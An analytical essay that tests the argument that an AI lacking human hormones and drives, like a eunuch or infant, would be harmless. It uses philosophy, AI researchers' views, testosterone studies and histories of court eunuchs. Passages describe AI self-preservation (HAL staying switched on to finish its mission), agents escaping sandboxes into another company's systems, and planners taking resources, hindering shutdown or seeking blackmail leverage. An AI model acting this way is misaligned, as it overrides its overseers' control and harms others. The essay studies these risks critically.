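# Would an artificial mind without human hormones and drives be harmless?

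## What is the claim that an artificial mind would be like a eunuch or an infant?

Some people fear that an artificial intelligence (AI), once it became clever enough, would turn on its makers. One common reply comes from biology. People fight, compete for rank and pursue sex because evolution built the brain circuits behind this behaviour, which hormones such as testosterone help to regulate. A computer has no glands and did not evolve, so an artificial mind might be as clever as any person and still have no wish to dominate anyone. In that respect it would resemble a eunuch (a castrated man) or an infant.

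The reply is that AI would lack human drives and that a mind without them would be safe. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other, as writers have done since the 1860s.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Human aggression, assertiveness and sexuality come from hormones and evolved brain circuits.
2. An artificial mind would have neither.
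3. It would therefore lack those motives.
4. Without those motives it would not behave dangerously.

Premise 1 is a biological claim that can be tested by checking whether real eunuchs and infants lack aggression. Premise 2 seems the safest of the four because AI systems have no glands, but the word "evolved" makes it open to challenge. If AI systems compete and developers keep the winners, this competition might produce selfish drives roughly as natural selection did.

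Premise 3 may not hold for today's leading systems. Developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing, and they may pick up human drives from it without having any testosterone. An older question is whether a mind can be capable and still want nothing.

The argument is reassuring only if premise 4 is true. Testing that premise means asking whether a goal can lead to harm without aggression, and examining why AI agents have done harm in tests and in the real world. Another question is whether caring drives would make an artificial mind safer, since a machine that lacks human rage may also lack human affection.

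As worded, the argument has logical gaps. Premise 3 follows only if "come from" in premise 1 means "come only from". Birds fly using muscle and feathers, for example, but an airliner flies without either. Premise 4 similarly requires those motives to be the only source of dangerous behaviour, or at least the only one worth worrying about. Sexuality is part of the comparison to a eunuch, but few people worry that computers will have sexual urges, so the argument depends mainly on aggression and assertiveness.

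Premise 3 also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that an artificial mind would lack some particular human motives, such as anger and the wish for rank. The strong version is that it would want nothing at all. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister takes the strong view in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* (2015). He describes the computer as a tool that is neither alive nor a product of evolution and does not care whether it survives. If a machine wants nothing, premise 4 is easy to believe, because the machine has no reason of its own to do anything. But premise 3 then needs far more support than the fact that machines lack glands. If the machine merely lacks anger and ambition, premise 3 is plausible, but premise 4 is harder to defend, because the machine may still have a task to carry out.

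### The terms

People use several of the words in this argument loosely, and some of the disagreement disappears once they are pinned down.

A *drive* is a standing internal push towards some kind of outcome, such as food, sex or status. Evolution shaped animals' drives, and hormones partly regulate them. Hunger, for example, keeps coming back whatever a person decides about eating. A *final goal* is something a person or system pursues for its own sake, as an amateur plays the piano because she loves playing. An *instrumental goal* is something a person or system pursues because it helps with something else, as when the pianist runs for the bus to get to her lesson.

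*Reactive aggression* is harm done in anger or fear, in response to a threat or provocation, as when a driver rams a car that cut him off. *Instrumental aggression* is harm planned to get something, with or without anger, as when a mugger picks a quiet street and knocks a stranger down for his phone. The comforting argument fits the driver most naturally. The mugger's plan requires only that he wants the phone and does not much mind what happens to the stranger.

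*Dominance-seeking* means wanting rank or control over others for its own sake, like a colleague who must chair every meeting even when it makes no difference who does. *Power-seeking* is broader and means acquiring resources, options or control for any reason. A couple who save money for emergencies are seeking power in this sense, though nobody would call them domineering. Taking away the human appetite for rank would remove one reason for seeking power but not the couple's reason, and this is where believers and critics of the argument disagree.

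An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A simple example is a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a flat and returns to its dock when its battery runs low. A *language model* is an AI system that developers train to predict text, mostly written by people, and then train further to act as an assistant or agent. A chatbot that redrafts a letter to a landlord is a language model. If developers let it send the letter, read the reply and decide what to do next, it is also an agent.

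### Two comparisons that predict different things

The eunuch stands for an adult intellect that has lost one drive but kept its knowledge, memory and reasoning. If artificial minds are like that, making them more intelligent should not make them more dangerous, because the missing drive is unrelated to intelligence and does not return. Defenders of the argument should prefer this comparison, since it allows a mind to be both highly capable and permanently well behaved.

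Castration removes one source of motivation but leaves the others. A eunuch still gets hungry and fears death, and may want money, revenge or high office. So even if an artificial mind were like a eunuch, that would support only the weak version of premise 3.

The infant stands for a mind that has not yet developed. Infants grow up, so the comparison applies only to current AI and, if anything, implies that later AI will cause trouble. A baby is also harmless largely because it is small and weak. It has strong drives, and studies of toddlers cast doubt on the idea that small children are peaceful. The comparison therefore fails to separate two reasons why a mind might do no harm, a lack of motive and a lack of means, and progress in AI removes the second.

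A defender might answer that human children mature on a biological timetable that ends in puberty, and that a machine has no such timetable. That is a fair point, but if the infant gains an adult's intellect and never gains an adult's drives, the comparison to an infant becomes the same as the comparison to a eunuch.

*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to the infant comparison on different grounds. It argues that neither babies nor AIs start out as blank slates. Parents cannot program a child to behave in just any way, and the lessons that work on children will not necessarily work on something else. People take for granted many behaviours that humans share, including love, a sense of humour and a tendency to get angry when shoved. The argument gives some support to the idea that an artificial mind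 need not have a human temper, but it also removes the hope that a kind upbringing would give it a human conscience.

No well-known author seems to have built this argument around the word "eunuch". The best-known versions refer to testosterone and alpha males. The introduction to *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who complains that tales of AI disaster project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and traces despots to "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. Eunuchs do appear in Anchovy House's *al-Mamluk Takeover*, an undated and mostly humorous Substack essay about the slave-soldiers who seized Egypt in 1250. It describes castration as "a hard-coded alignment solution" (alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend). But the joke is about how a ruler keeps powerful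 servants obedient, and has little to do with hormones. The essay's account is also not very reassuring about eunuchs, since when the sultan died, his widow and his eunuch liaison hid the death and ran the state together with the slave-soldiers' commanders.

### From Butler's machines to Skynet

The idea of a powerful machine without human passions is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch *Press*, under the name Cellarius. He describes machines as a new kingdom of life in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He imagines that their descendants would surpass us in both power and self-control: "No evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice, no impure desires" would trouble them, and ambition would never torment them. He adds that they would know no wants, which makes this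 a strong version of premise 3.

Butler nevertheless has these serene creatures end up in charge of people, as people are in charge of horses and dogs. No machine needs to plot for this to happen, because every day more people spend their lives tending and improving machines, until people can no longer do without them. Butler even expects the machines to treat people kindly, since the machines would depend on human care. He then calls, deadpan, for the destruction of every machine in the world. Even if the letter is not taken as a forecast, it describes a loss of human control without any aggression, so anyone who thinks that outcome bad has to examine premise 4 more closely.

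The Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion more briefly. It argues that AI systems will probably lack human motives such as aggression, but also empathy, fairness and respect, and will decide by whatever goals their designers gave them. A person without aggression still has those other restraints, but a machine might lack them too, which would make it different from a eunuch or an infant.

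The British mathematician Alan Turing brought the idea of an infant machine mind into computer science in 1950, when he asked how to build a machine that could pass for human in conversation. Turing (1950) guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty people could write that much in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. He wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and that so little mechanism would be easy to program.

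Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. This makes Premise 2 a little less obvious, because a machine may have no evolved circuits in the biological sense and still be the product of a long process of variation and selection.

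Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments, which he defined without reference to pleasure or pain. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal makes it more likely. These definitions, he wrote, "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". Because such signals carry very little information, the teacher would also need an unemotional channel, some symbolic language in which to give orders. In his example, the machine stores as established facts that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. From these it infers the order itself. The machine is built to act on any established order, so it starts the homework without ever feeling like doing it.

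This partly supports the comforting argument, because it shows how a machine could act on instructions without anything resembling a drive. But it also limits the argument, because if reward can build a lasting tendency in a machine that feels nothing, the absence of hormones does not settle which tendencies the machine will end up with. Turing added that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He did not promise that the child would be harmless, and his aim was to produce an adult mind.

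Informal versions of the argument replace the missing gland with some other missing part. One that still circulates is that Skynet, the military computer that attacks humanity to save itself in the *Terminator* films, has no limbic system, the set of brain structures that people usually associate with emotion. The science-fiction novelist Peter Watts made this remark to a French interviewer. In his blog post *Pursuant to Last Post’s Comment Thread about Machine Suffering…* (2012), he doubts that a machine without such structures would fear for its life, and adds that intelligence "doesn’t necessarily imply an agenda of any sort". He makes an exception for a software copy of a whole human brain, which would presumably include the brain stem and so would have wants and needs. Even this version of premise 2 therefore covers only some artificial minds.

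In the comments under the post, Thomas Hardman argued that a machine could conclude from efficiency alone that people were in the way, which he called "just bookkeeping". Another reader pasted in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a goal-seeking system will show unless its designers counteract it. Most of these tendencies would count as instrumental goals in the vocabulary above, and a machine could have them without having any biological drive, such as hunger. Much of the disagreement between people who say that AI has no drives and people who say that it must have some arises because they use the word in these two senses.

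The argument reached a wider public in 2015, when the website Edge asked scientists and other writers what they thought about machines that think. Baumeister's essay was one answer, and Pinker's *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) was another. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015), the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel wrote that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive, or more exactly to reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* later linked survival to domination. It argued that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and therefore no impulse to dominate.

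These versions differ over which missing part matters. Pinker points to the testosterone-sensitive circuitry of primates, Watts to the part of the brain that produces fear, and Pagel to the urge to reproduce. The difference is important because a system with no desire for rank might still act to keep itself running if its task required it.

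## Why might a mind without evolved drives never seek power?

Writers who expect AI never to seek power usually begin by separating intelligence from motivation. In his 2015 essay, Pinker bases this separation on the computational theory of mind, which treats beliefs as information, thinking as computation that a machine could do as well as a brain, and motivation as feedback and control. A thermostat is a very simple example of feedback and control. It compares a room's temperature with a target and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Engineers could give it a far better model of the building and the weather without changing its target.

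Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of attaining a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." So he asks why a very clever machine would want to disable its safeguards, as some people fear.

### Why people expect clever machines to be ambitious

In his 2019 essay, Pinker argues that people confuse intelligence with ambition because the two evolved together in humans. Natural selection is a competitive process, so human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. He thinks people wrongly assume that any intelligent mind would have such goals.

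He had made the same point in 2015 with a joke. Few people who predict disaster, he wrote, consider that AI might develop "along female lines", fully able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or rule over everyone. The joke is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence leads to tyranny, but it gives less support to the idea that a mind without evolved drives would be peaceful, since women evolved too.

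In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article that Turing Post dates to 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun compare intelligence to horns and sharp claws. Horns help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight, and Zador and LeCun think the same is true of intelligence. They argue that because machines have no evolved survival instinct, a machine can be intelligent without a drive to survive, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

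LeCun has since argued that humans, too, can be intelligent without wanting to dominate. According to a report reproduced in Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character*, he told the Financial Times that if the cleverest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

This part of the argument is sound, and many people who fear AI accept it. They often start from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is true, intelligence alone does not make a mind ambitious or kind.

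### What elephants suggest about testosterone

Zador and LeCun support their case with examples from two other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, but rival males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking correlates more closely with testosterone than with intelligence. They suggest that if people had evolved from elephants or orangutans, they might think of intelligence mainly as an aid to cooperation.

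Males and females of the same species are presumably about equally clever, so if only the males fight for rank, intelligence cannot be the explanation. But testosterone is not the only difference between the sexes. A male elephant that wins his fights gets to mate, and a female has much less to gain from fighting. Comparing the sexes therefore does not show whether the hormone or the reward matters more. The difference is important for AI because a machine has no testosterone, but people could easily put it in a situation where it gains by beating rivals. A more direct test would be to remove the source of the hormone, as castration does, and see what changes.

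LeCun later gave an explanation that leaves out testosterone. At a conference in India in February 2026, he said that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). This fits the 2019 examples poorly, since the female elephants are very sociable but have no clear hierarchy, and the male orangutans live alone but fight. Social life may well be part of why humans seek dominance, but neither explanation is secure enough to show that a mind lacking testosterone, or lacking social drives, would not seek it.

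### Living things have to keep themselves going

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) looks for a cause more basic than any single hormone. He begins by contrasting a river, which does nothing to refill itself when it runs dry, with a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find water. The animal has to act because its body constantly rebuilds its own parts using food, water and oxygen from outside, and it dies if this process stops. This self-rebuilding is called autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production".

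Natural selection then removed the organisms that were bad at keeping the process going. The survivors had an inner drive to maintain, repair and reproduce themselves. Things are good or bad for such an organism depending on whether they help it stay alive. Heylighen takes this distinction to be the origin of all value.

An animal cannot learn from a mistake that kills it, so it needs internal warnings. A bitter taste makes it spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they select against harmful actions before natural selection does so by killing the animal. Mechanisms that evolved more recently let an animal avoid harm earlier, so a person who sees a thorny bush can imagine the pain and walk round it. Hormones are part of this system, along with the senses, the immune system and many other mechanisms.

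The drive for dominance evolved because organisms had to compete for scarce resources, and those that acquired more and kept rivals away did better. In social animals this produced pecking orders, in which the strongest eat first. Heylighen sees the same instinct in human competition for wealth and status, and in the plots of would-be Roman emperors.

Heylighen finds none of this history in a language model. The model does not build or repair its own parts, and it produces answers for other people. Its users supply the goals. It can work out intermediate goals that serve theirs, but it has no basis for choosing ends of its own. If the electricity failed, he writes, the model would stop and do nothing to restore the supply, which the data centre maintains.

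Selection favours useful AI, because people keep the systems that help them and training strengthens the answers that people like. Heylighen expects this to make AI submissive, even slavish, and he worries more about chatbots that agree with a user's delusions than about ambitious ones. Language models pick up values from human writing, but he calls these *acquired preferences*, meaning that a model reliably favours some answers over others without needing anything for itself. He distinguishes them from the *inherent values* of animals, which come from the need to stay alive.

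Heylighen's account is more convincing than the one about testosterone, because it explains why so many different creatures, with and without testosterone, struggle to survive. It also gives a reason to expect that a language model would not want to live for its own sake. But in his example of the power cut, he only asserts how a model would behave, and the example fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than it fits an agent halfway through a long task with access to other computers.

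Heylighen's own description of training raises a further difficulty. He calls reinforcement learning, in which feedback strengthens successful behaviour, a more efficient form of the trial and error that underlies evolution. The outcome then depends on which behaviour the feedback strengthens. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, and extra money, computing power or passwords help it finish more, training could build a habit of collecting these things even though nobody selected the agent for survival. Heylighen sees nothing in the training of AI that would produce a desire for power, and he cites the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who compare the selection of AI systems to the domestication of animals.

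Heylighen and Pinker reach similar conclusions, but they also disagree about how goals relate to intelligence, so their arguments cannot simply be combined. Pinker thinks a machine would be safe because intelligence comes without goals. Heylighen thinks a language model learns knowledge and values together from the same texts, and that this is why it tends to give decent answers. If Heylighen is right, a language model starts out with more than the goals its users give it, and the argument that it is harmless depends on which human values it has absorbed.

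### The clever assistant who does not want the boss's job

LeCun points out that political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are cleverer than they are. Futurism quotes him asking why anyone should feel threatened by leading machines that are smarter than people. He expects AI to overtake humans in every field. But according to The Decoder, he expects people to remain the "apex species" because they will set the agenda. He promises that designers will make AI "like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". Such a system would not compete with people for the same resources, and survival would not be its main goal.

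LeCun has kept to this comparison. At an Nvidia conference he said "We're going to be their boss" (Entrepreneur, *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares how scientists will work with AI to the relationship between a professor and a doctoral student, except that a student is supposed to become independent eventually. AI systems would be a staff of diligent research assistants. They might be better at research than their human bosses, but the bosses would still tell them what to work on.

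LeCun's argument differs from the one about eunuchs, who are supposed to be docile because they lack something. In remarks that Futurism quotes, he says that evolution gave humans hardwired drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants will have hardwired drives too. On his account, engineers make the assistant docile by adding drives, so his reassurance depends on their knowing how to install the right ones.

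In India he said that machines will want domination only if people hardwire it into them, and added, "Of course, we won’t do that." That would be a good answer if engineers wrote a machine's motives by hand, but today's developers mostly train their systems with examples and feedback. Like the teacher of Turing's child machine, they may not know which tendencies they have built.

The comparison with human staff is also less comforting than LeCun intends. Plenty of civil servants who have no wish to become the minister may still fight hard for a bigger budget, more staff and a seat at the right meetings, because they cannot do their work properly without them. These officials seek power without seeking dominance. Their own consciences, auditors, laws and the possibility of dismissal all help keep them in check.

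### Seeking power for some other reason

Pinker, Zador, LeCun and Heylighen give good reasons to believe that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate. Premise 4 is still open, because an AI might seek power for some other reason.

In 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt urging the American government to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously. LeCun is right that Einstein did not want to dominate people, but Einstein still sought influence over policy because he feared that Germany might build the bomb first.

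In their 2019 article, Zador and LeCun assume that a machine would protect itself only if it had a survival instinct. One of their examples is HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which they say turns on the crew "in an act of self-preservation". In the film, however, HAL tells an astronaut that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. The scene is not evidence about real computers, but it illustrates a motive that Zador and LeCun do not discuss: staying switched on to finish a job.

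Pinker also considers machines that would do harm while single-mindedly pursuing a harmless goal. In 2015 he replied that engineers will build in safeguards, as they do with table saws and food processors, and that slow progress will give them plenty of time to make corrections. In 2019 he called such scenarios self-refuting, because a machine clever enough to carry them out would also be clever enough to understand what people meant. The first reply relies on careful engineers and the second on the machine's good understanding, so Pinker's case that AI is safe does not rest only on its lack of human drives.

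He also treats "amassing resources" as one of the goals that evolution happened to attach to human reasoning. That may be right for people, but resources are useful for almost any task, so a machine might collect them without having inherited a desire for them.

Pinker wrote in 2019 that no AI program had yet made a move towards taking over the lab. In July 2026, agents from the AI company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about this and other recent incidents. He replied that the agents were doing "exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them.

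The agents broke into another company's systems. If LeCun is right about them, they did so without any wish to dominate anyone, as he has always maintained. That would support the claim that AI lacks human drives but count against the claim that lacking them makes it safe. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable", and better sandboxes might prevent them, but then people would be safe because of the sandboxes rather than because the machine lacks ambition.

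Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun also argued, in Paris in September 2026, that language models are too limited to endanger humanity. That argument is about ability, so it applies little to the more capable systems he hopes to build himself. After leaving Meta he founded AMI Labs, and in June 2026 he said that its approach could lead to systems that predict the results of their actions and make plans, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

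In his conversation with Manyika, he explains how such planning would work. The system has a *world model*, which predicts the state of the world at time *t* + 1 from its state at time *t* and a possible action. By chaining these predictions, the system can estimate where a series of actions would lead. People specify the state they want, and an optimisation procedure searches for a series of actions that leads to it.

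People would still choose the goal, as LeCun says, but the procedure would determine the steps. Suppose the goal is a certain level of factory output. The surest plan might include taking electricity from other users or making it harder for staff to stop the machinery. The procedure could select those steps without any wish to dominate, unless the designers make them count against a plan. LeCun does propose to build in such limits as further objectives, but they would not follow from a lack of human drives alone.

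Of these writers, Heylighen comes closest to admitting that an AI without drives of its own could still gain power. He imagines a user who is about to lose his job and asks an AI for help. Trying to be useful, the AI looks for incriminating information about the user's boss, which it could use for blackmail, and so acquires power over another person. Heylighen proposes training models to refuse obvious wrongs such as blackmail. He also addresses the larger fear that an AI would gather power without limit to reach some goal, arguing that no system could compute all the possible steps.

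Heylighen makes one exception to his reassurance. If AI agents could copy themselves, and the copies varied, selection might start to favour the ones that spread best instead of the ones that people found useful. Agents that needed electricity to make more copies might begin to compete with people for it. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate.

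## Do real eunuchs and infants lack aggression?

Castration is a better test of whether males fight because of testosterone or because they have more to win, which Zador and LeCun's elephant example could not show. It removes the main source of the hormone and leaves most of the animal unchanged. In the mid-nineteenth century, Berthold removed the testes of young male chickens, which then grew up without the usual appearance or aggression of cocks. When he repeated the operation but gave the birds a testis from another chicken, they developed normally. Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2020) describe this experiment in *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* and add that castration also reduces aggression in mice and macaques.

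Castration has a limited effect on aggression even in animals. *Reproductive Control in Dogs with Emphasis on Anti-GnRH Immunocastration* cites many studies in which castrated males of various species fought other males less. In one study of dogs, however, aggression towards owners showed only a tendency to fall. The evidence that castration reduces aggression is much weaker in people than in animals such as chickens, which makes a eunuch a less convincing model for a peaceful machine.

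### Testosterone and human aggression

Geniole and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They kept three kinds of evidence apart. Some researchers measure people's usual (baseline) testosterone and ask whether those with more of it are more aggressive. Others measure how far testosterone rises or falls during a contest or an argument. A few give people either testosterone or a placebo and see what happens, and only these experiments can show that the hormone causes aggression. The meta-analysis produced these correlations:

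| Kind of evidence | Everyone | Men | Women | People studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline testosterone | 0.054 | 0.071 | 0.002 | 15,198 |
| Short-term change in testosterone | 0.108 | 0.162 | 0.010 | 1,463 |
| Administered testosterone | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.012 | 1,051 |

A correlation of 0 means a person's testosterone doesn't help predict how aggressive he is, and a correlation of 1 means it predicts his aggression perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in aggression between people that is associated with differences in testosterone. That share is about half of one per cent for men's baseline testosterone and under 3 per cent for short-term changes in men's testosterone.

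Suppose you pick two men at random and bet that the one with more testosterone is more aggressive. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.071 means you would win about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if you chose by tossing a coin. If you bet on the man whose testosterone had just risen more, you would win about 55 times in 100.

The link with baseline testosterone was stronger in studies that included criminal offenders (0.173) than in those that did not (0.032). This does not show that testosterone made anyone an offender, because contests and provocations also raise testosterone. Nautilus' *More Testosterone Won't Make a Better Soldier or a Tougher Man* (2026) responds to the American defence secretary's order to test service members aged 30 and over every year. According to its headline, aggression and strength drive testosterone levels, "Not the Other Way Around".

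There are too few experiments to settle the matter. Geniole and colleagues found no significant effect of administered testosterone, but their margin of error runs from slightly below zero to 0.108. That rules out a large average effect on the kinds of aggression researchers measured, but leaves room for a small one. The effect may also differ between men. *Exogenous Testosterone Rapidly Increases Aggressive Behavior in Dominant and Impulsive Men* reports a trial in which one dose did not change aggression overall, but raised it among men who already scored high on dominance or low on self-control.

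Chegeni, Pallesen and colleagues pooled 12 randomised trials of anabolic steroids (testosterone and its synthetic relatives) with 562 healthy men in total. After leaving out one extreme result, they found a small rise in self-reported aggression, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The rise did not appear in observers' reports, or when the analysis covered only larger doses taken over longer periods. If steroids reliably caused rage, as their reputation suggests, larger doses should have made the effect easier to see.

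Newer research has looked at related traits. In a trial published in 2025 by Anna Dreber and colleagues, 1,000 men took a single dose of testosterone or a placebo through the nose, then did tasks that measured generosity, competitiveness and willingness to take risks. The hormone made no detectable difference, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Testosterone doesn't affect men's economic decisions, large study shows*. Sánchez Rodríguez, Bailo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about risk in *No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion*. Hedrih's *The testosterone myth?* (2026) reports that they combined 52 studies and found a modest link only in those that used certain lottery tasks.

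A defender of premise 1 can still reasonably reply that nearly all these studies compare men with ordinary or higher testosterone, while the argument about AI concerns a mind that has none. You could hardly guess a car's speed on a motorway from how much petrol is in its tank, but a car with an empty tank stops. Answering this reply requires studies of men who have lost almost all their testosterone.

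### What castration does to desire and anger

Doctors can use drugs to lower a man's testosterone almost to nothing, then let it recover. *Effects of endogenous testosterone and estradiol on sexual behavior* (1994) describes a double-blind trial in which researchers did this to nine healthy men for six weeks and gave other men placebos or replacement testosterone. The nine men felt sexual desire less often, had fewer sexual fantasies and had less sex. All three returned to normal within three weeks of the end of treatment. The men's aggression, if anything, went up, though not by a statistically significant amount.

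*The effects of pharmacologically induced hypogonadism on mood in healthy men* (2004) describes a similar three-month experiment with 31 men. Each man spent one month on the drug plus testosterone and another on the drug plus a placebo. The loss of testosterone affected libido, hot flushes and the feeling of being emotionally charged. No other measured symptom differed significantly, though three men developed clinically important mood problems.

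By contrast, *Effects on behavior of modulation of gonadal function in men* (1994) reports that outward-directed aggression fell in all eight men whose testosterone was suppressed. Their inward-directed anger and their control of anger did not change. Samples of eight and nine men are both too small to settle the question, so the fair conclusion is that losing testosterone reliably weakens sexual desire but has no reliable effect on anger.

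Men who lose testosterone for longer are often more irritable. Many men with prostate cancer take drugs that cut off testosterone, which helps the tumour grow. *Androgen Deprivation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* lists irritability, tension, depression and loss of vigour among the mood changes doctors have seen in these men. Having cancer could also explain these changes. But *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly* describes a trial in which men with abnormally low testosterone received the hormone for eight weeks and became less angry than men on a placebo.

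The biologist Richard Wassersug, whose cancer treatment chemically castrated him, writes in Tikkun's *Embracing a Eunuch Identity* that the effect on his mind surprised him most. He found himself crying at other people's sorrows and joys. He wonders whether such tears come from compassion, which would make a eunuch warmer than the cold, calculating machine to which he is compared.

His research also suggests that castration changes personality little. In *Castration and personality*, a study Wassersug worked on, Treleaven, Jackowich and colleagues (2013) gave an online personality questionnaire to 122 voluntarily castrated men and 1,229 other men. The castrated men scored slightly higher on agreeableness, but the difference was not statistically significant. Castrated men who also took oestrogen were significantly more agreeable. Men who choose castration and answer surveys about it are unusual,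 so the result may not apply to others. Wassersug and Johnson (2007) argue that a man's response to castration depends more on his reasons for it than on physiology, since cancer patients often become depressed while voluntary eunuchs cope better.

None of these studies followed men for years to see whether they still wanted promotion, wealth or command. The best evidence on ambition comes from the courts that employed eunuchs.

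### Eunuchs who held power

In *The sexuality and social performance of androgen-deprived (castrated) men throughout history*, Aucoin and Wassersug (2006) reviewed histories of Rome, Byzantium, the early Islamic states, the Ottoman Empire, China and the Italian *castrati*, singers castrated as boys to keep their high voices. They found that eunuchs regularly held powerful posts and had a reputation for loyalty, wisdom and good management. Many were also sexually active despite castration. Aucoin and Wassersug wanted to reassure cancer patients and relied on other historians' accounts, which may have made their own account too favorable. The careers of individual eunuchs give a more mixed impression.

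Narses, a eunuch at the court of the Byzantine emperor Justinian, was already old when Justinian gave him command of the army in Italy. He defeated the Ostrogoths in 552 and killed their king. Zheng He, whom Ming soldiers captured and castrated as a boy, commanded the huge Chinese fleets that sailed as far as East Africa in the early fifteenth century. Both men used force on a large scale, but they used it for their emperors, as loyal commanders who had not been castrated might have done.

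The eunuch Wei Zhongxian acted in his own interest. In the 1620s he became the real ruler of Ming China because the young emperor left government to him. He controlled the secret police and had leading critics tortured to death, while officials around the country built temples in his honour. When a new emperor dismissed him in 1627, he hanged himself.

Agha Mohammad Khan Qajar was even more ruthless. Enemies of his family had him castrated as a small boy, so he never went through a normal puberty, but he was still able to hate and to want a throne. He spent much of his adult life fighting for control of Iran and made himself shah. In 1794 he captured Kerman, which had sheltered his last serious rival, and had a great many of its men blinded.

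Four careers show that a eunuch can be ambitious or cruel, but not how often eunuchs were. The Ming palace alone employed thousands, most of whom cooked, cleaned and carried messages, and historians remember the exceptions. Perhaps eunuchs were on average a little less ambitious than other men. Even so, Wei Zhongxian is a counterexample to the claim that a mind must be safe because it resembles a eunuch's.

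A defender of the comparison with eunuchs could answer that they are an imperfect test. Testosterone acted on a eunuch's brain before birth, and he inherited the same evolved brain circuits as everyone else, while a computer has neither influence. This is a fair answer, but if eunuchs can still want power because of circuits that castration does not affect, the defender cannot use them as evidence of how a mind without those circuits would behave.

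### Why rulers trusted them

Rulers had reasons to trust eunuchs even if eunuchs were not gentle. According to Big Think, people assumed that castrated Chinese officials had little reason to seize the throne because they could not father heirs and found a dynasty. Eunuchs could also work in the women's quarters without casting doubt on who had fathered the ruler's children.

This is a theory about incentives, and it would hold even if eunuchs were as ambitious and hot-tempered as anyone else. Similarly, a bank that requires two employees to sign every large payment does not assume that either lacks greed. Many court eunuchs had also come from far away as slaves or captives. With no powerful relatives nearby, they depended on the ruler for their position and sometimes their lives.

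The theory was flawed because a man can leave power to someone other than a biological son. After Agha Mohammad's servants murdered him in 1797, his nephew succeeded him, and the Qajar dynasty lasted until 1925. Cao Teng, a eunuch at the Han court in China, adopted a son whose grandson ended the Han dynasty in 220 and became the first emperor of the next one.

If eunuchs offer a lesson for AI, it concerns what a servant stands to gain. A ruler would have been foolish to trust a man with the treasury on the assumption that castration had made him honest. To use the rulers' actual method, developers would have to ensure that a system gained nothing by taking more power than they gave it, and leaving out hormones does not ensure that.

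### Angry violence and planned violence

Wei Zhongxian's purges needed planning more than temper, and much of the evidence on human aggression suggests that one can occur without the other. According to *Neurobiology of Aggressive Behavior*, reactive aggression comes with a sudden burst of the nervous activity that prepares the body to fight or flee, which the brain's outer layers fail to control. Instrumental aggression often involves no emotional arousal. *Cardiac Autonomic Function and Psychological Characteristics of Heterosexual Female Perpetrators* reports that people prone to reactive aggression tend to be worse at planning and self-control, while those prone to instrumental aggression are normal in both. Instrumental aggression is also associated with a low resting heart rate and with psychopathic traits such as a lack of empathy.

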